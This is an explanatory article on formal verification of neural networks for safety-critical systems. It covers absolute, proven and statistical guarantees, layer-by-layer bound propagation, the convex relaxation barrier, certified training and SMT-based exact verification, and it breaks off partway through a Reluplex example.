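# Formal guarantees for machine learning in safety-critical systems, and why verifiers are mostly deterministic

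## What counts as a guarantee about a learned component

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have used them for decades on microchips, railway signalling and flight software, where people wrote the rules the system follows and a program can use those rules in a proof. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. Today it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights. Engineers can inspect those weights but learn very little from them about what the component will do with an unfamiliar input.

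Designers nonetheless want such components in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill people or do serious damage. In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, a systematic review from February 2026, Newcomb and Ochoa describe networks that keep aircraft from colliding, control the distance between cars and predict the wear of aircraft equipment. Researchers call many results about such networks "guarantees", but these results differ widely in what they claim and how much anyone should trust them.

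### Networks, specifications and verifiers

A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds constants called biases, and applies an activation function to each result. In a ReLU network the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If h₀ is the input, layer i computes hᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ the biases. The last layer usually omits the ReLU.

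A ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, so the whole network is piecewise linear. The input space splits into flat-sided regions, and inside each region the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) builds on this fact. If the set of possible inputs is a union of polyhedra (flat-sided bodies in any number of dimensions), then so is the set of possible outputs, and a program can compute with that set.

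A very small network is enough to show most of what follows. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Each hidden unit is either on (its argument is positive) or off, which gives four cases. If both are on, y = 2x₁. If only h₁ is on, y = x₁ + x₂. If only h₂ is on, y = x₁ − x₂. If both are off, y = 0. When both inputs are within [−1, 1], none of these expressions exceeds 2, and y equals 2 whenever x₁ = 1.

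A specification is the precise statement to prove. It defines a set of inputs and a property that must hold for all of them. For the example network, the specification is that y ≤ 2.5 for every x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The case analysis proved this with a margin of 0.5. Doing the same by hand for a real network is infeasible, because a network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns.

Real specifications take the same form. Among the studies in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, Vidot and colleagues (2022) check an avionics network for monotonicity, the requirement that as a given input increases, the output either never falls or never rises. Genin and colleagues (2021) check that the vertical acceleration commanded by a collision-avoidance network stays within safe limits. Image classifiers are harder to specify, since no formula defines which images contain a pedestrian. Researchers usually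 settle for local robustness, which requires every image within a small distance of one correctly classified image to get the same class. In a closed loop, where the network steers a physical or software system and receives the results of its actions as input, the specification names starting states instead of inputs and constrains whole runs of the system.

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "holds" when the specification is false, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "holds" or "violated".

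A verifier can be sound without being complete, or complete without being sound. A program that returns "unknown" to every query is sound but useless, and one that chooses between "holds" and "violated" by coin toss is complete but worse than useless. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every true output and possibly others, and return "unknown" when that set breaks the requirement, because the offending point may not be a real output. A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if given enough time, which may be longer than anyone will wait. Soundness is essential for safety because an engineer can catch a wrong "violated" by running the network on the supposed counterexample, but a wrong "holds" provides no input to test.

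### What testing can and cannot settle

The simplest way to check a specification is to run the network on many inputs and look at the outputs. One wrong output is a counterexample, which proves that the network violates the specification. Passing every test shows much less, because testing cannot rule out errors on untested inputs, and the set of possible inputs is infinite or far too large to exhaust. Newcomb and Ochoa found this argument in many studies.

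Even the two-input example has too many possible inputs to test them all. If each input is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, it can take about 2.1 billion values between −1 and 1, which gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ pairs. Testing every pair at a billion per second would take over 140 years.

The tighter requirement y ≤ 1.99 is false. The inputs that violate it form a thin strip along the edge x₁ = 1, covering about 0.25% of the square. A hundred tests at uniformly random points miss that strip 78% of the time, and a thousand still miss it 8% of the time. A tester who tried the corners would find the failure at once, and good test teams do use that kind of insight, but in a network with thousands of inputs nobody knows beforehand where the failing inputs lie.

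### Claims and evidence

The results that people call guarantees differ in what they claim and in the evidence for them. The claim may cover every input in a stated set, or it may put an upper limit on the probability of a failure. Liang and colleagues draw the same line between qualitative verification, which asks whether all the permitted inputs lead to acceptable outputs, and quantitative verification, which asks what share of them do. The evidence may be a proof or a set of random samples.

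| | Evidence: proof | Evidence: random samples |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: every input** | Absolute guarantee | No guarantee, though one failing sample refutes the claim |
| **Claim: a probability** | Proven probability bound | Statistical bound, wrong with a stated chance α |

An absolute guarantee is a proof that the specification holds for every input, or every run, in the stated set. The case analysis above gives one for y ≤ 2.5. The guarantee is absolute only within that set, so it does not cover x₁ = 1.2. If the set is only a tiny neighbourhood of one image, an absolute guarantee may be of little use on the road.

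No absolute guarantee exists for y ≤ 1.99, because the statement is false. But if the inputs are uniformly distributed over the square, the probability of a violation is 0.250625%, by elementary geometry. This is a proven probability bound, a proof that the failure probability lies within stated limits, and the method of proof has no chance of error. The bound depends on the input distribution, however. If the inputs in operation cluster near x₁ = 1, violations will be far more common than one in 400, even though the proof remains correct for the uniform distribution.

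A statistical bound supports a similar claim through sampling. Suppose a tester who cannot do the geometry draws 1,000 random inputs and sees no violation. If the true failure probability were above 0.3%, this result would occur less than 5% of the time. The tester can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is at most 0.3%. Here α is 5%, which limits how often the whole procedure of drawing the samples and then stating the bound produces a false statement over many repetitions.

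Statistical bounds contain two probabilities, which readers often confuse. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) point out in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that such a result shows, with high confidence, that a system meets its specification with some chosen probability. Because the confidence is limited by the finite amount of data, more sampling improves it, but does not make the system more likely to meet its specification.

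Verdicts based on samples are also asymmetric. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove this for a simple sampling procedure applied to a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step and keeps a memory between steps. If the procedure returns a counterexample, the network certainly misclassifies that sequence. The network may still fail after a result of "property satisfied", but only on sequences whose total probability is below a chosen ε, and even that bound has some chance of being wrong.

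In the remaining cell, at the top right of the table, the claim covers every input but the evidence is a sample. Testing a finite number of random points cannot establish such a claim without knowledge about the points in between, such as a proven limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. With such a limit, a fine enough grid of tested points covers the whole set, but that argument is a proof and belongs on the left of the table.

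The table is not a ranking, since Cleaveland and colleagues chose sampling deliberately. They say that proofs about a network in a closed loop often assume complete knowledge of the system, do not allow for randomness, are conservative, and require a lot of computation. They wanted results for an underwater vehicle and a small racing car in noisy surroundings, where they could obtain a statistical bound.

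### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Discussions of verification use the word "deterministic" in three senses, and sliding between them causes real confusion.

In the first sense, "deterministic" describes the network. A trained network with fixed weights computes a fixed function, so the same input gives the same output, apart from small rounding differences when hardware adds numbers in a different order. Newcomb and Ochoa's phrase "non-deterministic behaviors of modern ML models" is misleading as a description of such a network. Randomness enters through training, which usually starts from random weights and shuffles its data, so two training runs give two different functions. It also enters through a robot's noisy surroundings and, in a language model, through a separate step that may draw the next word or word fragment at random from the probabilities the network computes. *Probabilistic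 Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) treats this last case, and argues for a probabilistic method because it studies a process of many generating steps rather than a single pass through a network.

Calling a verifier "deterministic" can mean that its verdict does not depend on random draws, so the same query always gives the same answer. The term is most useful in this sense.

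In the remaining sense of "deterministic", the verdict carries no probability of error, which is close to soundness. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* calls Marabou, ERAN and α-β-CROWN, three well-known programs for proving properties of feed-forward networks, "deterministic verifiers" and contrasts them with statistical methods. The label seems to mean both that the verdict is repeatable and that it is error-free.

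Repeatable and error-free are different properties, though. Fixing the seed of a sampling program's random number generator makes it return the same verdict on every run, but doesn't change the chance that a "holds" verdict rests on an unlucky sample. Conversely, a solver that chooses at random which case to examine first may, under a time limit, return "holds" on one run and "unknown" on the next. Every "holds" is still a proof, because the random choices affect only the order of the work.

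Every object in the method of Khmelnitsky and colleagues is deterministic in the first sense, but a favourable verdict from it is still statistical. The network they verify computes a fixed function. They approximate it with a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and exactly one next state for each symbol, and use an exact algorithm to compare the automaton with the specification. The verdict is statistical because they check the automaton against the network only by testing it on random sequences.

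### What the published studies offer

The most recent systematic review of the field is by Newcomb and Ochoa, who searched four digital libraries for work published from 2020 to June 2025. They found 916 papers: 215 in IEEE Xplore, 300 in the ACM Digital Library, 266 in Science Direct and 135 in Springer's library. After screening titles and abstracts, they kept 46. An earlier systematic review, *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021), covered 2015 to 2020 and looked at certification more broadly, including formal verification, explainability and uncertainty estimation.

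The newer review groups its 46 studies into eight families by technique. It gives no totals for the families, so the figures below come from counting the studies under each heading. The last column shows where each family fits in the table of claims and evidence.

| Family | Studies | What it can deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation: compute a set containing all outputs | 12 | Absolute guarantee |
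| SMT: turn network and specification into logical formulas for a solver | 11 | Absolute guarantee |
| Integer programming: turn them into linear constraints with whole-number variables | 4 | Absolute guarantee |
| Model checking: explore the states of a model of the system | 9 | Any of the three, depending on the model and the algorithm |
| Run-time verification: watch the system while it operates | 7 | Absolute guarantee if a proved fallback takes over; otherwise a warning about the current run |
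| Shields: replace unsafe actions before they take effect | 1 | Absolute guarantee, relative to a model of the surroundings |
| Control barrier functions: score states so that the system can always stay among the safe ones | 1 | Absolute guarantee if someone proves the score valid; statistical evidence if they sample |
| Risk verification: estimate how bad the worst runs are | 1 | Statistical bound |

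The first three families account for 27 of the 46 studies, and all of them aim at statements about every input. The nine model-checking studies are mixed. Three explore models without probabilities, and four use sampling. The other two, by Tao and colleagues (2025) and El Mqirmi and colleagues (2021), check abstract models of agents trained by trial and error. Such models can contain probabilistic steps, in which case an exact calculation can give a proven probability bound. Proven probability bounds are thus the rarest kind of result in the collection, which is a little surprising because Liang and colleagues consider quantitative verification "far more useful" than all-or-nothing verification.

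Run-time methods also differ in what they guarantee. Cofer and colleagues (2022) pair a collision-avoidance network with a monitor and a safe backup planner, and they prove properties of the parts that control when to switch. The guarantee then covers the guarded aircraft, whatever the network does. Ferrando and colleagues (2023) monitor whether a conversation with a chatbot follows a set protocol. Their monitor can report a breach in the current conversation, but it doesn't prove that later conversations will follow the protocol.

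How many of the 46 rest a favourable verdict, at least in part, on random samples? Newcomb and Ochoa give no such figure. Sorting the studies by their evidence puts the number at six or more. Four are the model-checking studies just mentioned:

- Liang and colleagues estimate by random sampling the share of inputs that lead to acceptable outputs.
- Khmelnitsky and colleagues test their automaton against the network on random sequences. The review describes this the other way round, with sampling used to compare the automaton and the specification, but in the 2020 version of the work that comparison is the exact step.
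- Adelt, Bruch and colleagues, in *Shielded Learning for Resilience and Performance Based on Statistical Model Checking*, prove safety by deduction and support their performance figures with samples, so that a single system carries two kinds of guarantee.
- The remaining study lets a network make the choices in a model with random events, and then samples runs of the combination.

The fifth is the risk study of Cleaveland and colleagues. The sixth is the one barrier-function study, *Safe Value Functions* by Tan, Acero and colleagues (2024), which Newcomb and Ochoa report verifies its function and can then use it as a formal safety certificate. In the earlier version of the work, *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) measure validity as the fraction of sampled states at which the defining conditions hold, although a true barrier function needs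 them to hold at every state. On a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, three of their five designs scored on average between 0.48 and 0.75. When they used the learned functions to filter a random controller's actions, even the best design let some failures through. They attribute this to the score giving only statistical evidence, and call it "a statistical argument for safety, rather than a formal proof". They explain that a formal proof would require some knowledge of the system's dynamics, which they treat as a black box.

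The count is at least six, because the review's summary of the barrier study does not mention sampling and other summaries may omit it too. A few cases are also a matter of judgement. Samadi and colleagues (2024) flip randomly chosen bits in a network's stored weights, to imitate memory faults, and run a solver to see which safety properties break. Each solver verdict is a proof, but it covers only the sampled faults. Kirov and colleagues (2023) use random simulation only to look for a violation after their over-approximation has returned "unknown". No favourable verdict depends on the simulation, so the count excludes their study.

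The 40-to-6 split probably overstates how much work on machine-learning safety relies on proof rather than sampling, because of how Newcomb and Ochoa selected studies. They removed every article that did not mention "formal methods" or "formal verification". In Springer's library, which supplied 22 of the 46 studies, they also required a word such as "formal", "verification" or "runtime" in the title, which cut the initial results from 705 to 135. People who prove theorems about networks tend to use those terms, but people who bound a failure rate from test data often call their work testing, statistics or reliability engineering, so the search would have missed most of their papers.

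## Bounding a network's outputs layer by layer

The largest family of verifiers in Newcomb and Ochoa's review computes over-approximations. These verifiers pass the whole set of permitted inputs through the network one layer at a time, and after each layer they produce a simply shaped set that contains every value the layer can output.

The underlying theory is abstract interpretation, which analyses a program by running it on simplified sets of values instead of individual values. It was used on aircraft software long before anyone tried it on neural networks, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* treats the aircraft work as the standard for learned components to match, partly because the technique scales well. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought it to neural networks.

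### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number its own lower and upper limit. Suppose the inputs x to an affine layer z = Wx + b lie in a box with centre c and radius r (half its width in each direction). Then z lies in a box with centre Wc + b and radius |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. This radius covers the worst case, in which every input moves in the direction that pushes z furthest. ReLU's output never decreases as its input grows, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Interval bound propagation applies these two rules through all the layers, which takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

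In the example network, x₁ and x₂ each have centre 0 and radius 1. The arguments x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ therefore have radius 1 + 1 = 2 and lie in [−2, 2]. ReLU turns both ranges into [0, 2], and adding them gives y ≤ 4.

The true maximum is 2, and the error comes entirely from the final addition. The unit h₁ reaches 2 only at x = (1, 1), and h₂ reaches 2 only at x = (1, −1), so no input brings both to 2. A box contains a separate range for each number but no information about how the numbers are related, so the interval rule adds two maximum values that cannot occur together.

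### Linear bounds and backward substitution

A verifier can preserve such connections by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of constants. Affine layers are already linear and need no approximation. A ReLU with l ≥ 0 passes its argument through unchanged, and one with u ≤ 0 always gives zero. Only an unstable unit, with l < 0 < u, needs a relaxation:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ between 0 and 1.

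The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The graph bends upwards, so it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced a method called CROWN that uses these lines, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, introduced one called DeepPoly. The two are mathematically identical, as Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*. To find an upper bound on an output, the verifier works backwards:

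1. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each unit by its upper line if the unit's weight is positive, and by its lower line if the weight is negative.
3. It rewrites the arguments of those lines in terms of the layer before, and collects the terms.
4. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, and then picks the corner of the input box where the resulting linear function is largest.

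In the example both units have l = −2 and u = 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Substitution gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which is not possible under the interval rule, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. This method takes more computation because every hidden unit in a deeper network needs its own l and u, and finding good values requires a separate substitution starting at each unit.

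The slope λ affects how tight the lower bound is. In the example, λ = 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact, while λ = 1 gives only y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. CROWN chooses the lines separately for each neuron. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that the verifier α,β-CROWN also tunes its bounds by gradient ascent (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). This tuning is sound because every λ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a bad choice only makes the bound looser.

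The specification y ≤ 2.5 is true, but the upper bounds of 4 and 3 are both too large to prove it. The verifier cannot return "violated" because it has no real counterexample. For instance, the relaxation reaches 3 at x = (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, but running the network on that input gives h₁ = h₂ = 1 and y = 2. The verifier cannot return "holds" either, because it would have the same evidence for the false specification y ≤ 1.99, whose limit is also below the upper bound of 3. The only sound answer is therefore "unknown".

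### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is a set of points of the form c + ε₁g₁ + … + εₖgₖ, where c and the g's are fixed vectors and each ε ranges from −1 to 1. Coordinates that depend on the same ε move together, so a zonotope captures dependencies between coordinates. An affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope. At an unstable ReLU, the verifier encloses the ReLU's graph between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l) and adds a new ε to cover the gap between them. In the example this gives h₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₁/2 and h₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1/2 + ε₂/2. Their sum is x₁ + 1 + (ε₁ + ε₂)/2, which ranges from −1 to 3.

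Singh, Gehr and colleagues built the verifier DeepZ on this idea in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). They reported a verification accuracy of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden units, with an average runtime of 133 seconds.

A star set has the same form, c + α₁v₁ + … + αₖvₖ, but the α's may satisfy any list of linear inequalities. This lets a verifier cut the set along z = 0 and treat each piece exactly. But the number of pieces can double at every unstable unit. To avoid that, the verifier can keep one star and add a variable h for the unit's output, with h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These three inequalities enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle. The verifier then finds the largest output by solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

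| Method | Range for y in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | About two runs of the network |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | One extra term per unstable unit |
| Linear bounds with λ = 0 | 0 to 3 | A backward pass per bounded unit |
| Star set with triangles | 0 to 3 | Linear programs |
| Star sets with exact cuts | 0 to 2 (the true range) | Up to 2ⁿ sets for n unstable units |

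The zonotope's lower limit is looser than the interval one, so neither method is better in every respect. A verifier can use both, because every true output lies in both ranges and therefore in their overlap, here 0 to 3. Among the studies in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, Hafaiedh and colleagues (2025) use this by running several incomplete verifiers in parallel and intersecting their intervals before moving on to the next layer. Meyer (2023) intersects bounds computed over every contiguous block of layers, and allows the weights as well as the inputs to vary within known limits. Choi and colleagues (2025) extend star sets to recurrent networks by unrolling them, making a separate copy of the recurrent layer for each time step.

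### Soundness survives depth but tightness does not

Let f₁ and f₂ be two layers, and let F₁ and F₂ be the rules that a verifier uses to push sets through them. Each rule is sound on its own: fᵢ(S) ⊆ Fᵢ(S) for every set S of the chosen shape. Then

f₂(f₁(S)) ⊆ f₂(F₁(S)) ⊆ F₂(F₁(S)).

The first inclusion holds because enlarging a set of inputs cannot remove any outputs, and the second because F₂ is sound. The same step applies to each further layer. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) rely on this property in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. A developer can therefore prove one rule for each type of layer and then apply the verifier to a network of any depth. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so rounding errors need separate treatment.

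The chain of inclusions also explains why bounds get looser with depth. F₂ has to cover all of F₁(S), including points that no actual input produces, so error from one layer carries into the next as if it were real variation.

Two affine layers that cancel each other out show how loose interval bounds can become. The first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second takes half the sum and half the difference of those, which returns x₁ and x₂ unchanged. If each input lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after the first layer and the same range after the second. After ten such pairs, the outputs still equal the inputs, but the interval bound on x₁ is [−1024, 1024].

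Linear bounds are exact in that case because it contains no ReLUs. They loosen at unstable units. At z = 0 the upper line lies −ul/(u − l) above the true value, a gap that grows as the range [l, u] widens. These gaps widen the ranges in the next layer, which makes more units unstable and increases the gap at each one. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, warn that this compounding can be a serious problem for very deep or recurrent networks.

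### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph between l and u, so it is the tightest convex relaxation of one unit in terms of its argument z. Salman and colleagues proved that a large class of methods, including zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, can never give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the triangle at every unit. They call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to the example network, whose upper bound stays at 3 even with triangles.

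A limit on paper might not matter in practice, if existing methods were losing most of their precision to shortcuts in the computation. To find out, Salman and colleagues solved the linear programs to optimality, which took more than 22 CPU-years. One of their networks classified handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. It had two hidden layers of 100 units and had been through adversarial training, in which the training data include images altered to fool the network. They allowed every pixel to change by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and asked for what share of test images such a change could cause an error:

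- An attack succeeded on 15.86% of the images.
- An exact solver with a time limit of one hour proved that the share was at most 34.37%.
- The best possible triangle relaxation proved only that it was at most 61.59%.
- A fast approximate method proved that it was at most 71.34%.

So perfecting the relaxation closed only about a quarter of the gap between the fast method and the exact solver. This is fairly strong evidence that the barrier was the main problem, at least for small networks like these.

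Baader and colleagues found that triangle bounds can be loose even for very simple functions. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the triangle gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can be as high as 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. They also prove that no finite ReLU network computing this function gets exact triangle bounds on every box, so redesigning the network does not solve the problem.

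One way past the barrier is to use more information about each unit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still relaxes one neuron at a time, but more tightly than the triangle does. Its fast algorithm outperformed the strongest possible method subject to the barrier. The max function shows the benefit of considering a unit's individual inputs as well as their weighted sum z. Since x₁ and x₂ are both at most 1, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ gives max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) an upper bound of exactly 1.

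Multi-neuron relaxations enclose several ReLUs in one joint convex region. For the example network, the tightest such region around h₁, h₂ and their arguments gives y ≤ 2, which finally proves y ≤ 2.5. The bound is exact because the output is a linear function of h₁ and h₂, and a linear function has the same maximum over a set as over its convex hull.

The success does not extend to every network. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives a counterexample in which the first layers can produce the points (2, 0) and (0, 2), but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The remaining layers compute |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, where u₁ and u₂ are the outputs of the first layers. This is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every point the first layers can produce.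 The verifier therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, although the true minimum is 1.

Scaling up the last layer's weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues extend the result to common smooth activation functions and to relaxations that span several layers, as long as these relaxations cover less than a fixed fraction of the network's depth. They formalised all their proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

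These worst-case theorems concern networks built to make the method fail, so they do not show how large the error is on a typical trained network. But they rule out a complete verifier that relies on convex relaxation alone. Mao and colleagues prove that splitting the input region into suitable pieces restores exact bounds, and they recommend using relaxations inside branch and bound, which does the splitting. Rewriting the network also works in theory, but their construction requires the exact output bounds in advance, and the verifier was supposed to find those bounds.

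### What intervals alone can prove

Intervals are the loosest method here, but they can still give tight bounds for some networks. Baader and colleagues recount an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error ε > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within ε of the true range on every box. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) extends this line of work to the rounded arithmetic of real computers.

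Mirman and colleagues proved what seems to be the opposite. For a task with only three points on a line, no feed-forward ReLU network of any shape can be fully proved robust with intervals, even though a network with one hidden layer can classify the same points robustly.

The two results are compatible. In the three-point task, the regions around differently labelled points meet, so the output has to approach zero at the border, and any error ε, however small, makes the proof fail there. If there are gaps between the regions, the earlier theorem applies, but the network may need more than one hidden layer. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, Mirman and colleagues show that one hidden layer is not enough for interval proofs at radius α once there are 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), which is nine points at α = 0.5.

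### Training a network to be easy to bound

Because only some networks have tight bounds, developers can try to train one that does. Ordinary training reduces the network's loss, a measure of its error, on the training images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst altered image that an attack has found, which may not be the worst one that exists. Certified training reduces an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which it computes by passing a whole box of altered images through the network.

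Salman and colleagues found a much smaller gap between the proved bound and the exact error in a network of the same size that had been trained against a relaxation's bound. Its exact robust error was 14.45%. The best triangle relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.24%, and the fast method gave 18.32%. The network made slightly more mistakes on unaltered digits, 4.09% compared with 3.33% for the other network.

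The loss of accuracy is much greater on harder images. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a certified network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same seven-layer architecture. Standard accuracy below is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no permitted change alters the answer. CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small colour photographs.

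| Images and permitted change per pixel | Teacher, standard accuracy | Certified network, standard accuracy | Certified network, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 40.06% | 28.19% |

A change of 8/255 means eight steps on the usual 256-step brightness scale, which is hard to notice. Protecting against it lowers accuracy by almost 20 points compared with the teacher. The full loss is larger, because making the teacher robust had already lowered its accuracy somewhat. In 2021, Mirman and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 95%, though such networks are not limited to this small architecture.

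Melis and colleagues list the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero because the verifier could not prove any of the ten images tested per teacher robust within 1,000 seconds. Ten is a small sample. If a quarter of all images could be proved robust, ten failures in a row would still happen about 6% of the time. The broader claim that adversarially trained networks are hard to verify has much more support, including experiments by Salman and colleagues.

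Loose intervals work better in training than tighter relaxations. Jovanović and colleagues (2022), cited by Baader and colleagues, attribute this to the bound from tighter relaxations, which can jump or change too much when the weights change and is therefore hard to optimise. But training on intervals alone constrains the network so heavily that accuracy suffers. Recent methods therefore mix the interval bound with the loss from an attack, or push only a small box around an attacked image through the network.

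The mixture is no longer a sound bound on the worst case, but this does not weaken the final guarantee. Training only has to produce a network that is easy to verify. Melis and colleagues then check the trained network with α,β-CROWN, whose proofs do not depend on the training method.

Progress has been slower than the number of new methods suggests. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned four of these methods with the same automatic search. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training reached 35.35% certified accuracy, half a point below the new method of Melis and colleagues. An architecture that limits how fast the output can change does better there, at 40.39%. The newer methods do bring gains when the permitted input changes are smaller, and Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% on Tiny ImageNet with an existing method,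 higher than the figure in the table.

Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the same test images they use to report results. Tuning on separate images almost always gave worse results on CIFAR-10. The published percentages are therefore too optimistic as estimates of how many new images a verifier could certify, although each certified test image still has an absolute guarantee for its own small neighbourhood.

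## Exact verification with solvers and branch and bound

Interval and linear bounds left the example specification y ≤ 2.5 at "unknown" because they could not bring the upper limit on y below 3. A complete verifier has to settle such queries, usually by dividing them into cases until every case is easy. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest results of the field's main contest, in which the four highest-placed tools all work this way. They differ in how they choose the cases and how they settle each one.

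### Verification as a search for a counterexample

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. To use one as a verifier, an engineer asks it for a counterexample. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, write the query as a single formula:

φ(x) ∧ N(x) = y ∧ ψ(y)

Here ∧ means "and", φ describes the permitted inputs, N is the network, and ψ is the negation of the requirement. For the example network the formula consists of:

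- the input set: −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- the network: z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂), y = h₁ + h₂
- the negated requirement: y > 2.5

If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a permitted input that produces a forbidden output, so the verdict is "violated". If the solver proves that no solution exists, the formula is unsatisfiable and the verdict is "holds".

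Everything in the formula is linear except the two ReLUs. Linear constraints alone are fairly easy to solve, even with many thousands of variables. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases, "on" (z ≥ 0 and h = z) and "off" (z ≤ 0 and h = 0). Isac and colleagues give each ReLU an extra variable a = h − z, which can never be negative, so "on" means a = 0 and "off" means h = 0. Once the solver has chosen a case for every ReLU, only linear constraints remain. The example has four on-off combinations, with y = 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 0. None of them allows y > 2.5, so the formula has no solution and the specification holds. The same combinations prove the tighter limit y ≤ 2.

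### SMT solvers

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle constraints that mix logical choices with arithmetic. One part of the solver makes the true-or-false choices, and another, the theory solver, checks whether the resulting arithmetic constraints are consistent.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced an SMT solver for linear arithmetic with ReLUs. It extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable. When a value lies outside its permitted range, the algorithm changes other values to bring it back, until everything fits or the constraints turn out to contradict each other. Reluplex treats the two sides of a ReLU, z and h, as separate variables. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains, it lets them disagree for a while and repairs the disagreement later. On the example, a run could go like this:

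1. Simplex ignores the ReLUs and finds x₁ = x₂ = 0, h₁ = h₂ = 1.3 and y = 2.6, which satisfies all the linear constraints.
2. The first ReLU is wrong, since z₁ = 0 but h₁ = 1.3. The solver raises z₁ to 1.3 by moving to x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.3.
3. The second ReLU is still wrong, with z₂ = 0.7 and h₂ = 1.3. Raising z₂ to 1.3 as well would need x₁ = 1.3, which is outside the input set.
4. After a few failed repairs the solver splits on h₁ and treats "on" and "off" separately.

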